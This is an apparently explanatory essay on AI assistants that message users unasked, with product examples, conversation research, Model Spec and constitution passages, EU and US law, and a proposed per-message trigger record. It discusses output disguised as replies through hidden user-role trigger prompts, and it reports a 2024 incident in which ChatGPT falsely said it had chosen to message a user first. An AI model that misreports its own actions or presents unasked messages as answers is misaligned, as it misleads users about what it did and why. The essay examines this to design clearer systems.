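# Marking messages an AI assistant sends unasked, so users do not take them for replies

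## Which messages count as unrequested

Suppose someone spends ten minutes asking an AI assistant about hotels in Lisbon. The assistant then writes, without being asked, that the person's internet bill has gone up and that another provider charges less for the same speed. This message appears directly under the last answer about hotels, in the same typeface and friendly tone, so only the change of subject suggests that it isn't a reply.

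The bill example comes from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which gives it as the first everyday example of what its always-on assistants, called dots, do for people before they ask. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, dots also have the shared thread, with scheduled reports and unprompted updates arriving in the same conversation.

Four terms help to sort such messages. A *reply* answers something the user has just asked or said, such as "Which of these hotels has a lift?" A *proactive message* is one the assistant sends without a user request immediately before it, such as a notice about a bill. A *standing request* is an earlier instruction that covers later messages, such as "tell me when the price drops". An *unrequested addition* is material inside a reply that the user's question did not call for, such as a recommendation to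 buy travel insurance when the user asked about the lift.

These terms overlap. A price alert is a proactive message because the user said nothing just before it arrived, but the user also made a standing request for it. A message is fully unrequested only when the user neither spoke just before it nor gave an earlier instruction that covers it.

People use the word "proactive" in two ways. When OpenAI launched scheduled tasks in ChatGPT, it said that they let the program "proactively reach out to you on a scheduled basis" (quoted in Popular Science's *How to use tasks and reminders inside ChatGPT*), although the user writes the schedule. In *Proactive Computing*, a survey of the field, Lee (2026) reserves the word for systems that infer a need and then deliver information or act without an explicit request. Lee adds that such a system must also decide whether, when and how to step in, so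 prediction alone does not qualify. The broader use is more practical for anyone designing a message thread, because a scheduled report and a message sent on the model's own initiative look alike to the user, with no question above either.

### A scale of cases

The internet bill can illustrate the whole range. The *trigger*, in the last column, is the event that caused the message.

| Case | What the user said | Who chose the subject | Trigger |
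|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | "Why is my internet bill higher this month?" | The user, just now | The user's turn |
| Scheduled report | "On the first of each month, list my bills." | The user, earlier | A clock |
| Alert the user set up | "Tell me if the internet bill goes above $60." | The user, earlier | A change in data |
| Message the model chose to send | Nothing about bills | The model | The model's own judgement |

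Real messages seldom fit exactly one row. An alert, for example, gets closer to the bottom row as the user's instruction gets vaguer. A limit of $60 leaves the model nothing to judge, while "tell me if anything looks off with my bills" leaves it nearly everything. One of OpenAI's examples for dots is watching for apartments that match the user's budget and preferences, and only the budget is a number. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), since September 2026 users have also been able to describe in plain language what ChatGPT should follow in a connected app. A change in that app then starts the task, but a model still decides whether the change matches the description.

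Scheduled messages leave a similar gap, because the user sets the time but may specify little about the content. The tester in TechRadar's *I just tried ChatGPT's new 'Scheduled Tasks' feature* asked for reminders to practise the saxophone three evenings a week. The first reminder came that evening and included a couple of links to songs to learn, which pleased the tester. Strictly, the tester hadn't asked for the links, but they arguably fit ChatGPT's promise of reminders "focused on making consistent progress".

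Some replies are also hard to classify. GPT-6, which OpenAI brought to ChatGPT in October 2026, can start answering while it is still working and then add findings without another prompt. These later findings are part of the reply because the user's question prompted them, but they may appear under the wrong question if the user has since asked about something else. Since 9 October, OpenAI's coding tool Codex has offered some users a suggestion for their own next message. The user presses Tab to accept it and can edit it before sending. Codex's response is a reply because the user chose to send the message, even if the model wrote that message too.

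### The forgotten briefing

It can be unclear whether a recurring message counts as unrequested. For example, a user might switch on a morning briefing in March and still receive it every day in October, with no memory of having wanted it.

When a user has forgotten asking for a regular briefing, the stored settings still show a standing request, but the briefing seems unrequested to the user. It makes sense to classify the message by the settings, because software cannot observe what a person has forgotten and so could not consistently record a class that changed whenever someone's memory lapsed. The user may still be as puzzled about why the assistant is writing as someone who never made the request. A designer therefore has to treat an old standing request as valid while assuming that the user may not remember it.

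A briefing is easy to classify when the user once asked for it explicitly, but often the original request is less specific. ChatGPT Pulse, a daily briefing that OpenAI launched in 2025, chose its topics from the user's saved memories, ratings of earlier items, direct feedback, any connected apps, and news and trends, according to OpenAI's help article *ChatGPT Pulse*. The news and trends included material only related to what the user had looked at before. A user who left Pulse on had accepted a delivery every morning without asking for any particular subject. It is better to consider the briefing and its items separately, because the user's choice covers the briefing's arrival but may not cover a given item in it. The same distinction applies when the user writes an instruction instead of leaving a setting on. "Give me daily suggestions that I might find useful" is a standing request in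 the user's own words, but almost any subject fits it.

Sometimes the user has made no choice. OpenAI kept dots off by default in Enterprise workspaces at their launch in September 2026, but had them on by default by December. An employee may then get messages because of OpenAI's default, or because an administrator left it in place. A default is not a standing request, and it seems wrong to count it as one just because the user could have changed it. Darrel Vaughn objected to getting messages this way in *"PULSE" Please Remove/ disable this feature on mobile*, a complaint on OpenAI's community forum. He paid for ChatGPT's Pro plan, had never asked for Pulse and could not get rid of it. Another member told him that the memory settings would disable it. Vaughn answered that this did not appear to work, and that OpenAI's automated support had told him there was no opt-out. OpenAI's later help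 article does describe one.

When OpenAI expanded dots in December, it added a view that lists what a dot is working on and what it is watching in the background, and users can delete tasks there. This is a sensible remedy for stale requests, but it only helps people who think to look, and someone who has forgotten a request has little reason to check.

### Automation bias and its two errors

Where a message came from matters partly because people tend to let an automated aid's output replace their own checking. This tendency is called *automation bias*, a term from research on aircraft cockpits, and it leads to two kinds of mistake. In a *commission error*, the person acts on wrong advice. For example, the assistant misreads a one-off installation fee as a price rise, and the user changes provider without opening the bill. In an *omission error*, the person misses a problem because the aid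 did not report it. For example, the user relies on the assistant to catch price increases and stops reading bills, then misses an increase that the assistant did not catch.

Unlike replies, proactive messages encourage the omission error, because once an assistant has sent a few useful warnings, users start to take its silence to mean that all is well. Someone who has to ask about the bill knows they won't hear about it otherwise.

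### The Office assistant and Horvitz's principles

Software that offers help without being asked is nearly thirty years old. Office 97, Microsoft's office suite, had an animated assistant, a paperclip by default, that offered help when the user's actions matched a pattern. Its best-known line began "It looks like you're writing a letter". Many users found it maddening. Microsoft turned it off by default in 2001 and left it out of Office 2007, but its bad reputation has lasted. Axios' *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you*, a report on the launch of Pulse, cited the paperclip as a warning that nobody wants a bot to pester them.

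In 1999 Eric Horvitz, whose earlier research at Microsoft had contributed to the assistant, published *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. In a mixed-initiative interface, either the person or the program may take the next step. Horvitz set out twelve principles for when the program should take it. Among other things, the program should allow for its uncertainty about what the user wants, time its offers to suit the user's attention, limit the harm from a wrong guess, and let the user call it up or dismiss it quickly. His test case was LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's email program. When the user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to arrange a meeting, then did nothing, asked the user, or drafted the appointment without asking.

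The choice between acting and doing nothing comes down to a short calculation. Let $p$ be the probability that the user wants the help. Let $B$ be what the user gains if the program acts and the help is welcome, and $C$ what the user loses if it acts and the help is unwelcome, each measured against doing nothing. Acting has the higher expected value when $pB > (1-p)C$, which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{C}{B + C}.$$

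With a gain of 3 and a loss of 1, the program should speak up when its confidence is above 25%. If the user is busy and the loss from an interruption is 6, the threshold rises to 67%. Horvitz also gave the program the option of asking first, which has its own gains and losses and is usually the best choice at middling probabilities.

None of the twelve principles covers telling the user which side started the exchange. There was less need for such a principle in 1999. The paperclip's offer began by mentioning the letter on the screen that had triggered it, so few people can have mistaken it for an answer to a question they had asked. An unrequested message in a chat thread has no such cue. It also seems less disruptive than a cartoon bouncing over the user's work, which suggests a lower $C$, and therefore a lower threshold and more messages. If users sometimes take these messages for replies,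 $C$ should also account for that mistake.

### The products in late 2026

AI makers' argument for having assistants message users first has hardly changed. OpenAI argued in 2025 that a chatbot that only answers is limited by what people know to ask for. In *Profoundly Proactive*, the investor and blogger M.G. Siegler (2026) describes a "blank page" problem, in which people do not know where to begin, and a separate problem, in which people who can ask for anything may be overwhelmed and ask for nothing. He acknowledges that proactive messages also keep people using a product after their first idea has run out, and warns that people will switch the service off if it sends too many messages or draws too visibly on personal data.

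**ChatGPT Pulse** came first, on 25 September 2025, as a preview for Pro subscribers on mobile. It ran on a schedule. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025), ChatGPT reviewed its memory of the user, their chat history and their feedback each night, plus Gmail and Google Calendar if the user had connected them, and presented the results the next morning as a set of cards. Each card lasted one day unless the user saved it or asked a follow-up question.

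Pulse no longer exists in that form. OpenAI gave 14 days' notice of its retirement and pointed users to scheduled tasks. The index of help articles in OpenAI's *ChatGPT* now covers scheduled tasks and dots but not Pulse. OpenAI explained that proactive features had proved most useful when the user could steer them. Before the launch, many of its student testers had begun to see the use of Pulse only after telling it what they wanted. A prompt from Justin Bleuel of the ChatGPT team, shared in the forum thread *What has ChatGPT Pulse done to help you?*, rebuilds the briefing as a scheduled task. It is an instruction to review recent chats, memories and connected accounts at 8:00 every morning and pick four to six relevant items. The user gets much the same briefing as before, and the model still chooses the subjects, but the briefing now follows a written request.

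The less steerable kind of message can also be useful. One student OpenAI quoted was glad of an item on train bookings in Taiwan because he would never have looked for the information. OpenAI picked the testimonial, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens, but it illustrates what a system limited to standing requests would miss.

**Dots** followed on 29 September 2026, at first for Pro and Business Premium subscribers. In December OpenAI extended them to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide, and to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. A dot's message can start from a schedule, a change in a connected app, or what OpenAI calls proactive research, in which the dot looks through connected sources before the user has requested anything. Search Engine Journal, quoting OpenAI's help pages, reports that the research tools can read and take private notes but cannot directly write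 to other people, change content through plugins or control a browser. OpenAI's ordinary approval rules apply to anything the dot does with its findings. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Dots AI agent* describes an early tester who forgot to send an invoice. The dot noticed, prepared the invoice and submitted it once the tester approved. Messages arrive in the dot's conversation in ChatGPT and, since 28 October, as phone texts for some Pro users in the United States. Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* confirms that texting stayed limited to Pro after the December expansion.

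Google's **Gemini Tasks** sends messages about price drops, parcel deliveries and subscription renewals, as well as a daily briefing, when data changes or at a set time. *Google Messages gets Gemini Tasks integration for delivery updates, price alerts* (Sood, 2026) describes a November test version for US users that delivers these messages as texts in Google Messages. The user must first enable Tasks in the Gemini app. A flight price alert is plainly something the user sets up, but Sood does not say whether a renewal reminder needs its own instruction. Users can also ask ordinary questions and send photos and documents in the same text conversation, so replies and alerts appear in one thread, as they do with dots.

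Muse, Meta's consumer assistant, appeared in mid-September 2026, about two weeks before dots. Siegler, who tested both, says assistants of this kind monitor a person's inbox, calendar and to-do list and work out what to nudge them about, so the trigger lies somewhere between a change in data and the model's judgement. Muse delivers the results in a feed and as direct nudges. Siegler also mentions Instinct, a start-up whose assistant contacted new users from the outset to tell them what it could do. Such messages belong at the unrequested end of the scale but fit it badly, because the company sends them to get people started, whether or not anything in the user's affairs has changed.

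**Duet**, from Anthropic, is the newest and the least documented. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) for 21 October announce a research preview of "a new app where Claude [Anthropic's model] works as a proactive agent" for Pro and Max subscribers. The entry does not specify what triggers a message. Duet is a separate app, so its messages presumably arrive there.

In June, Anthropic introduced Claude Tag, a proactive workplace assistant that works inside Slack and can bring up forgotten threads and tasks. Fortune (2026) notes that it operates in public channels as a visible member of the team, whereas Slack's own assistant talks to one person privately. A message in a public channel can be a reply to the colleague who asked for it but unrequested for everyone else who reads it.

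## Why an unmarked message misleads, and what the rules require

The message about the internet bill stood out in the Lisbon thread because it had nothing to do with hotels. An unasked message that fits the conversation is harder to recognise. Suppose the user asks which hotels on their list would suit their mother, who can't manage stairs, and the assistant recommends two. That evening a fall in prices triggers a proactive message about another hotel on the list: "The Hotel Aurora has rooms free on your dates for €140." The message is true, but the user may well take it as a reply to their question and conclude that the Aurora has a lift, which the assistant never checked.

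### Questions and answers come in pairs

Research on ordinary conversation helps to explain the mistake. In *Opening Up Closings* (1973), the sociologists Emanuel Schegloff and Harvey Sacks described the *adjacency pair*, two turns by different speakers, one directly after the other, in which the first limits what the second can be. Examples are a greeting and a return greeting, or a question and an answer. Once one person has produced the first half, the other is expected to produce the second. Schegloff had already used about 500 recorded police telephone calls to examine how strong this expectation is, in *Sequencing in Conversational Openings* (1968). Listeners take whatever comes next as the second half if they can, and if they can't, they notice that it is missing. A question even affects how they understand a turn that plainly isn't an answer. If a guest asks what a room costs and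 the clerk says "How many nights?", the guest takes this as a step towards the price.

In the Aurora case the assistant had already answered, so the question-and-answer pair was complete. The user still has reasons to read the new message as part of the answer. People often add to an answer after giving it, and GPT-6 now does so in ChatGPT. Before proactive messages arrived, everything an assistant wrote in a thread was a response to the user, so users also have reason from experience to expect a reply. Several hours of silence would end a spoken exchange, but a thread hides the gap by putting the evening's message directly beneath the afternoon's.

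Someone who picks up a ringing phone knows that the other side started the call. A notification gives the user the same cue about a proactive message, but only if they open the thread from it. The thread itself has no such cue, so a user who comes back the next morning to carry on about hotels can't tell that the message was unprompted. Face to face, people solve this problem with words. Schegloff and Sacks observed that speakers introduce an out-of-place remark with "by the way" to warn the listener not to interpret it by its position.

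*Interactional Coherence in CMC* (1999), by the linguist Susan Herring, describes online group chats in which participants cope even though other people's messages often separate an answer from its question. They know that several people are typing at once, but a user alone with one assistant can't explain a misplaced message that way.

In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice proposed that people assume their conversation partners are cooperating, which includes following the maxim "Be relevant." When a remark doesn't seem relevant, the listener assumes whatever would make it so. In Grice's example, a driver beside a stopped car says they are out of petrol, and a passer-by mentions a garage round the corner. The driver concludes that the garage is probably open and has petrol to sell, because otherwise the remark would be pointless. In the same way, the user can conclude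 that the Aurora has a lift, since a free room there would not otherwise help with the question about stairs.

All of this work is about people talking to people. It is reasonable to infer that users bring the same habits to chat assistants, because assistants closely copy the form of human conversation. If they do, better targeting makes the problem worse, because a proactive message that closely matches what the user is thinking about is easier to mistake for a reply.

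### What the user wrongly believes

Someone who takes a proactive message for a reply can pick up three false beliefs.

1. **"I asked for this."** The user looks for a question they never typed, or assumes they have forgotten it. They are also less likely to look for the setting that would stop such messages, because they don't know that there is anything to stop.
2. **"The assistant worked on my question."** The user assumes that the assistant took account of everything they had said, including the stairs. They may then skip a check they would otherwise have made, which is how a commission error starts.
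3. **"I chose the subject."** The user sees no selection to question. After three messages about cheaper broadband, they may decide that broadband is a problem in their life, when the model or its maker picked the subject from many others.

A message can cause one of these beliefs without the others. Someone with a standing request for daily suggestions did ask, but the model chose the subject. Someone who set a price alert for the Aurora both asked and chose the subject, but could still wrongly think the alert reflected the stairs. A label reading "You didn't ask for this" would therefore be false for many of the messages that mislead people.

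### Whether a true message can deceive

The Aurora message can deceive even though it contains no false sentence. In *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012), the philosopher Jennifer Saul discusses a story about Saint Athanasius, whose persecutors met him on a river, failed to recognise him and asked where Athanasius was. To mislead them, he answered truthfully that Athanasius was not far away, and they hurried on.

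Under a common philosophical definition, deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to hold a false belief. The Aurora message's position in the thread leads the user to believe something untrue, but whether this was intentional depends on what the people who built the assistant knew and wanted.

If a company knows from testing that users often take proactive messages for replies, it deceives them by leaving the messages unmarked to get users to act on them more often, or by instructing the model to write each message as though continuing an earlier answer. If nobody at the company thought about the problem, the messages still mislead people, but it seems wrong to call anyone a deceiver. Once complaints or tests reveal the problem, leaving the design alone is a choice, and the company no longer has that excuse.

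The model's intent is harder to judge, because the model may not know how a message will look to the user, or that nobody asked for it. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), a public description of how OpenAI's models should behave, reserves the "user" role for what people type, but also allows it to serve as a "catch-all" for other data the model should receive. Software could therefore put a note about hotel prices where the user's words normally go, and the model could sincerely answer it as a request. Users typically see only the messages the product is set up to show them, so the user might not see the note and would end up with a false belief, although nobody had lied.

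So disguised output is deceptive, even when every sentence is true, if the company intends or knowingly tolerates the disguise. Accidental disguise is better described as misleading. The difference matters less to a designer than it might seem, because the user is equally mistaken in both cases and the same mark would correct the mistake.

Some of these mistakes are harmless. A user who wrongly thinks they asked about an internet bill still learns that the bill has gone up, and will probably open it before changing provider. A mistake generally matters if the user would act differently knowing what had triggered the message. The traveller booking for their mother, for example, would check for a lift.

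### The user who switched it on

The best argument against marking these messages is that some users have agreed to receive them. A user who has switched on price alerts knows that the assistant will write when prices change. An unmarked message misleads only people who assume that everything in the thread is a reply, and this user has no reason to assume that. A label on every message also takes up space to repeat what the user already knows, and people soon stop reading labels that add nothing new.

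This works for the alarm clock because an alarm clock does only one thing. A mixed thread contains both replies and proactive messages, and knowing that the assistant sometimes writes first doesn't tell the user which messages it started. While the feature was off, the user could safely take every message for a reply, but once it is on, they have to work out which messages are replies. A user can remember switching on price alerts and still take the Aurora message for a late addition to the answer about stairs.

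The argument also assumes that the user remembers switching the feature on, but someone who set up a morning briefing long ago may not. And it assumes that the reader is the person who made that choice, which often isn't so on a shared account. Suppose a couple plan the Lisbon trip on one account, and one partner sets up price alerts while the other asks about stairs. The second partner has never seen the alert settings and has good reason to take the message as an answer. Employees are in much the same position when their workspace has proactive messages on by default, though it may be that none of them switched the feature on.

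The objection still holds for some messages. If the user set the limit that triggers an alert, and the alert appears in a separate list, its location already shows what it is and a label would add little. The case for marking is strongest where replies and proactive messages share a thread and the model chose the subject.

### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) says that Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with. This includes creating false impressions on purpose through technically true statements or selective framing. The rule plainly covers a model that words an unrequested message to look like an answer, but it less clearly covers a model that writes an honest sentence which the app then displays in a misleading place.

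The constitution also holds uninstructed behaviour to a higher standard than instructed behaviour. Anthropic compares this to how people judge a financial adviser, who is more to blame for moving a client's money into bad investments spontaneously than for doing so on the client's instructions. By this reasoning, Claude should be more careful about a message it decides to send than about a report the user scheduled. But the passage is about avoiding harm. It applies to whether Claude should send a message and what the message should contain, and doesn't cover telling the user who started the exchange.

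Anthropic also wants Claude to share relevant information by default, so Claude has a reason to mention things nobody asked about. But the January constitution contains no rule for messages that Claude starts. It came out five months before Claude Tag and nine months before Duet, so Anthropic wrote it when Claude mostly responded to messages.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec included a rule that the model should not mislead users, either with untrue statements or by deliberately withholding information that would materially change their understanding of the truth. The trigger for the Aurora message is arguably such information, since the user would read the message differently if they knew it. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI's March post about how it writes the document, describes truthfulness as a default that users and developers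 can override only with an explicit instruction. That default shouldn't weaken just because a product mixes replies with unasked messages.

The same post also covers hidden objectives. In a section of the Spec called "No other objectives", OpenAI commits to optimising the model's responses for the user's benefit, and not for revenue or for time in the app that does the user no good. This commitment covers why an assistant sends a message. OpenAI would break it if a dot wrote about the Aurora mainly to bring the user back to the app, even if the message was perfectly labelled, but could keep it while sending helpful messages that look like replies. Users can't check the motive from the thread in either case.

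OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and introduced it in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of its five values is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Starting a conversation is something the model does, so a model that pretended the user had started it would violate that value.

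Two other parts of the revision are more relevant to the problem. One covers context from earlier conversations. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports an example in which the model compares job offers and uses a priority the user mentioned before, such as predictable hours. The model may do so if it makes the assumption visible and lets the user correct it. In the Lisbon case, the assistant would open with "You were looking at the Aurora earlier, and its price has dropped", which removes most of the confusion. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who compared the new version with the old one, summarizes part of the guidance in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) as advice to work remembered details in "silently or naturally" where possible. That is fine in a reply, where the user's question explains why the detail is there. In a proactive message,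 using memory silently removes one of the few clues to why the assistant is writing.

The other relevant part, which Mowshowitz quotes, lets the model help users reflect on what they want but forbids it to treat its prediction of what a user will decide as a decision the user has already made. OpenAI's example is an angry email that the user might regret sending. Disguised output similarly presents the model's guess about what the user would like to know as something the user has asked.

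OpenAI has also considered how an old instruction should apply later. According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, if a user has told ChatGPT to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse and later requests a chocolate fondant, ChatGPT should ask one question and then place the order if they confirm. The user speaks first in this example, so it offers little guidance for an instruction that triggers an unasked message months later.

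OpenAI's published list of changes covers context, memory, personalisation, human agency, oversight and side effects, but contains no rule for messages the model starts. The omission may be partly deliberate. OpenAI explained in its March post that the Spec describes the model, not the entire product, and the product determines where a message appears and whether it has a label. A model could follow every line of the Spec inside an app that makes its proactive messages look like replies. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version.

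### The law

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people, such as chatbots, so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person in the circumstances. Providers must give this information clearly, at the latest when the person first interacts with the system.

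This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments the EU adopted earlier that year, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems but not this one. It also gave providers of generative systems already on the market a few more months to meet a separate duty in Article 50, to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. That mark identifies content as artificial, so it would be the same on a reply and on a proactive message, since a model writes both.

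Article 50 therefore does little for the traveller. Anyone using ChatGPT knows that it is an AI, and nobody has to tell them again with each new message. The rule matters somewhat more when an assistant writes by text message, because its messages appear alongside those from friends and family, but even there one clear notice at the start would normally be enough.

Article 5 of the Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if they materially distort a person's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. An unmarked message about a hotel price almost certainly falls outside the ban, though it might cover a company that disguised messages on purpose to push people into ruinous investments.

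American rules also focus on whether the user is talking to a machine. Since 2019 California has prohibited using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. The state's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires a notice that the chatbot is not human where a reasonable person would think it was. If the operator knows a user is a minor, the law also requires a reminder of this at least every three hours. The reminder is closer to the repeated marking needed in a thread that mixes replies with unasked messages, but it still identifies only the chatbot, not which messages were unasked. Advertising and direct-marketing law applies to some unasked messages because they sell something.

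None of these laws requires an assistant to disclose who started an exchange. A company could tell the traveller on the first day that they were dealing with an AI, send the Aurora message unmarked months later, and still comply with Article 50.

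## Recording what set off each message

An app can mark the Aurora message only if its software still has a record of what started the message when displaying it. Developers usually get a chat model to write first by giving it input that looks like a user's message, so the stored conversation contains the unasked message in the same form as a reply. The software should be able to record the difference easily, because it started the message.

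### How a price drop becomes a user's turn

Chat models normally run after a user has written something, and some model providers enforce that order. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people run themselves and reach through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. According to OpenClaw's *Transcript hygiene*, the software adds a tiny user message if a conversation for Google's models would otherwise begin with the assistant. For Anthropic's models, it merges consecutive user messages so that user and assistant messages strictly alternate.

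A developer who wants the model to write unasked therefore supplies a *hidden trigger message*. Software writes this text and gives it to the model as if it were a turn in the conversation, but doesn't show it to the user. In the Aurora case the steps might be:

1. A monitor detects that the Aurora's price has fallen to €140.
2. The software writes "The Hotel Aurora now costs €140. Tell the user if this is useful" and puts it where the user's words normally go.
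3. The model reads the conversation, which now ends in what looks like a request, and answers: "Sure, here's the latest on the Aurora."
4. The app hides the text from step 2 and shows the answer beneath the afternoon's question about stairs.

"Sure" is a sensible response to step 2, but the app has hidden step 2 from the user. The nearest visible question is the user's own, so "Sure" looks like a reply to that.

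OpenClaw's documentation describes a feature called a heartbeat, which can send users alerts they didn't ask for. Every 30 minutes by default, OpenClaw runs the model in the user's main conversation with a standard prompt, sent "verbatim as the user message". The prompt tells the model to read a checklist file, follow it strictly, and answer HEARTBEAT_OK if nothing needs attention. The software discards that answer, even if the model has added up to 300 characters to it. If the user has chosen the setting, alerts go to the chat app the user last used. The stored transcript can keep the prompts and OK answers, but the web chat's history hides them, so someone reading the chat sees the alerts without the prompts that led to them.

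Hermes, an agent from the AI company Nous Research, does much the same with instructions the user writes. A user can tell it to check a software test every 15 minutes, and the program later inserts that instruction into the conversation "as a plain user-role message", according to Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*. The user role is less misleading here because the user did write the words, but they wrote them once, perhaps hours earlier, and the model receives them again as if the user had just sent them.

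### One template for a timer and a button

Yoshida, Tateno and colleagues (2026) published the full text of a hidden trigger message in *AToM CoWriter*. Their app, built mainly at Sony, helps people write short stories. Every 30 seconds, it summarises the writer's typing, deleting, scrolling and cursor movements. A language model uses this summary and the draft to guess which of six mental activities the writer is engaged in, such as generating ideas or revising.

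Once the writer has typed nothing for 20 seconds, the software puts the guess, the idle time and the draft into a template and sends it to a coordinating model called the Main Agent. The template also contains a statement that the writer has been idle and a question about what they probably need. The Main Agent then runs up to three of fourteen specialised agents, which write suggestions in the background. A small dot shows the writer when a suggestion is ready.

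The writer can also press a Help button, which uses the same template, so the Main Agent receives "User has been idle" even when the writer has just asked for help. The code can distinguish the timer from the button because they are separate events, but the template does not pass that difference to the model.

The interface also doesn't show the writer which suggestions were requested. Both kinds appear in the same place, and Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that their origin was "often indistinguishable". They suggest that this may have helped writers feel the stories were still their own. It probably does little harm in a story, where the writer can judge a plot twist without knowing who proposed it. It would matter more for a hotel booking, where the user needs to know whether the assistant took the stairs into account.

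The template also gives the Main Agent an unreliable guess about the user. In an earlier test on 152 moments when writers reported being stuck, the guess matched the writer's own choice among the six activities 54% of the time. The template labels the guess as a prediction, but a developer who copies this design should make sure nobody later reads it as something the user said.

### The trigger record

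The remedy is to store the facts separately from the conversation, in a *trigger record* attached to each message. Five fields are enough for most cases. The table shows them for the answer about stairs and the Aurora message that followed it, assuming the user had set no price alert.

| Field | What it stores | Answer about stairs | Aurora message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | Who decided that there should be a message | The user | The model |
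| Trigger | The event or events that caused it | The user's turn | A change in data, then the model's own judgement |
| Standing request relied on | The earlier instruction, with its author and date | None | None |
| Time | When the model started and when the message appeared | 15:20:04 and 15:20:11 | 19:05:30 and 19:05:48 |
| Message answered | The user's message that this one responds to | Message 41 | None |

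The **Message answered** field separates replies from proactive messages. If it contains a message number, the text is a reply. When GPT-6 adds findings to an earlier answer, the field keeps the number of the original question.

The **Standing request relied on** field separates proactive messages the user arranged earlier from those the user never requested. It should identify the version of the instruction in force when the assistant sent the message. Otherwise, a user who lowers a price limit from €150 to €120 may look back at an old alert for €140 and think the assistant ignored the limit.

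The **initiator** of a message is whoever chose to have it sent, and the **trigger** is the event that set it off. A clock may trigger both a report that the user scheduled and a briefing that the company switched on by default, but the user initiated the first and the company initiated the second. On a shared account or in a workplace, the initiator field should also identify which person made the choice.

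The trigger field may need more than one entry. An OpenClaw heartbeat can start because the interval has passed, a background task has finished, or someone has typed a command to wake it. In each case, the model then decides whether anything deserves the user's attention. If the record contained only "clock", a message the model chose to send would look like a report the user had scheduled. The field should list the events in order.

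The record needs two time values because starting the model doesn't guarantee a message. Hermes counts each heartbeat once the agent begins to run, but Nous Research warns that this count doesn't prove that the model responded or that the user received anything.

Every field should also distinguish "none" from "unknown". In the "message answered" field, "none" means the software checked and the user had asked nothing. "Unknown" means the information is missing, perhaps because the message predates the record. An app that treats "unknown" as "none" will wrongly label old replies as unrequested.

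The code that starts the model should fill in everything except the time of appearance before the model writes, then copy the record to whatever the model produces. Much of the information already exists. OpenClaw flags heartbeat runs internally and measures a conversation's idle time from the last real message, ignoring heartbeats. Apache SkyWalking's *Claude Code Glossary*, from an open-source monitoring project, lists an origin field in the transcripts of Anthropic's coding tool as the record of what triggered an entry. According to the glossary, notifications from background tasks appear inside user entries, where a separate origin field is useful.

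*vCon Generation Provenance* (2026), a related draft standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force, defines a record of how a model produced a piece of dialogue, for use in a format that stores conversations. It counts system instructions and templates as part of the prompt. Keeping the full prompt would therefore preserve a hidden trigger message, but the prompt doesn't always show who started the exchange. For example, AToM CoWriter's prompt would include the statement that the user had been idle whether or not the user had pressed Help.

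### What email worked out in 2004

Email programs faced a similar problem with holiday notices and automatic reports. *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (Moore, 2004), also known as RFC 3834, defines a header called Auto-Submitted, a line of data that travels with the message but that most people never see. It has two main values for automatic mail. "Auto-replied" marks a direct response to another message, such as an out-of-office notice. "Auto-generated" marks a message from an automatic process, often a periodic one, that doesn't directly respond to anything, such as a nightly backup report. Automatic responses should also carry the usual In-Reply-To header, which identifies the message they answer, as the "message answered" field does.

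The standard keeps this data separate from the visible wording. An automatic response may begin its subject line with "Auto:" to help the reader, but Moore advises that mail software should not treat that prefix as evidence that the message was automatic. Anyone can type "Auto:", and programs may translate it. Automatic responders are also supposed to leave a message unanswered if its header marks it as automatic. Without a rule like this, two out-of-office programs could keep replying to each other.

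People found even this simple division hard to apply. Moore notes that some widely used mail servers labelled their "could not deliver" notices as auto-generated, when they should have labelled them as auto-replied. The sender hadn't asked for the notice, but it was a response to their email. A chat assistant has the same borderline case when a user asks it to book a table and it reports ten minutes later that the restaurant is full. That message is still a reply, so its record should point to the booking request.

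Moore's standard is only a partial precedent. It covers email and excludes instant messaging, and its header mainly distinguishes messages written by machines from those written by people, whereas an assistant writes both its replies and its unasked messages. The header's two values also cannot record a standing request, so a report that someone subscribed to and one that nobody wanted would both be marked "auto-generated". RFC 5436, which updated the standard, partly filled this gap by adding a third value, "auto-notified", for notices sent by a user's own mail-filtering rules.

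### Why the model should not declare it

Instead of recording the trigger, a developer might instruct the model to begin each unasked message by saying that the user did not ask for it. This is easy and will often work, but the model has to work out who started the exchange from the same conversation that obscures the trigger.

In September 2024, a bug made ChatGPT appear to message users first. Laptop Mag's *ChatGPT is doing something strange, and it could change AI chatbots forever* (2024) reports that a Reddit user, SentuBill, opened the app and found a new conversation in which ChatGPT asked, "How was your first week at high school? Did you settle in well?" SentuBill asked whether it had just messaged first, and ChatGPT replied, "Yes, I did!" Tangermann's *OpenAI Says It’s Fixed Issue Where ChatGPT Appeared to Be Messaging Users* quotes the next sentence, in which ChatGPT claimed it had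 wanted to check in and hear how the week had gone.

OpenAI told Laptop Mag that the model had been responding to a message that hadn't sent properly and appeared blank, and that it then either wrote something generic or drew on its memory of the user. The company said it had fixed the problem.

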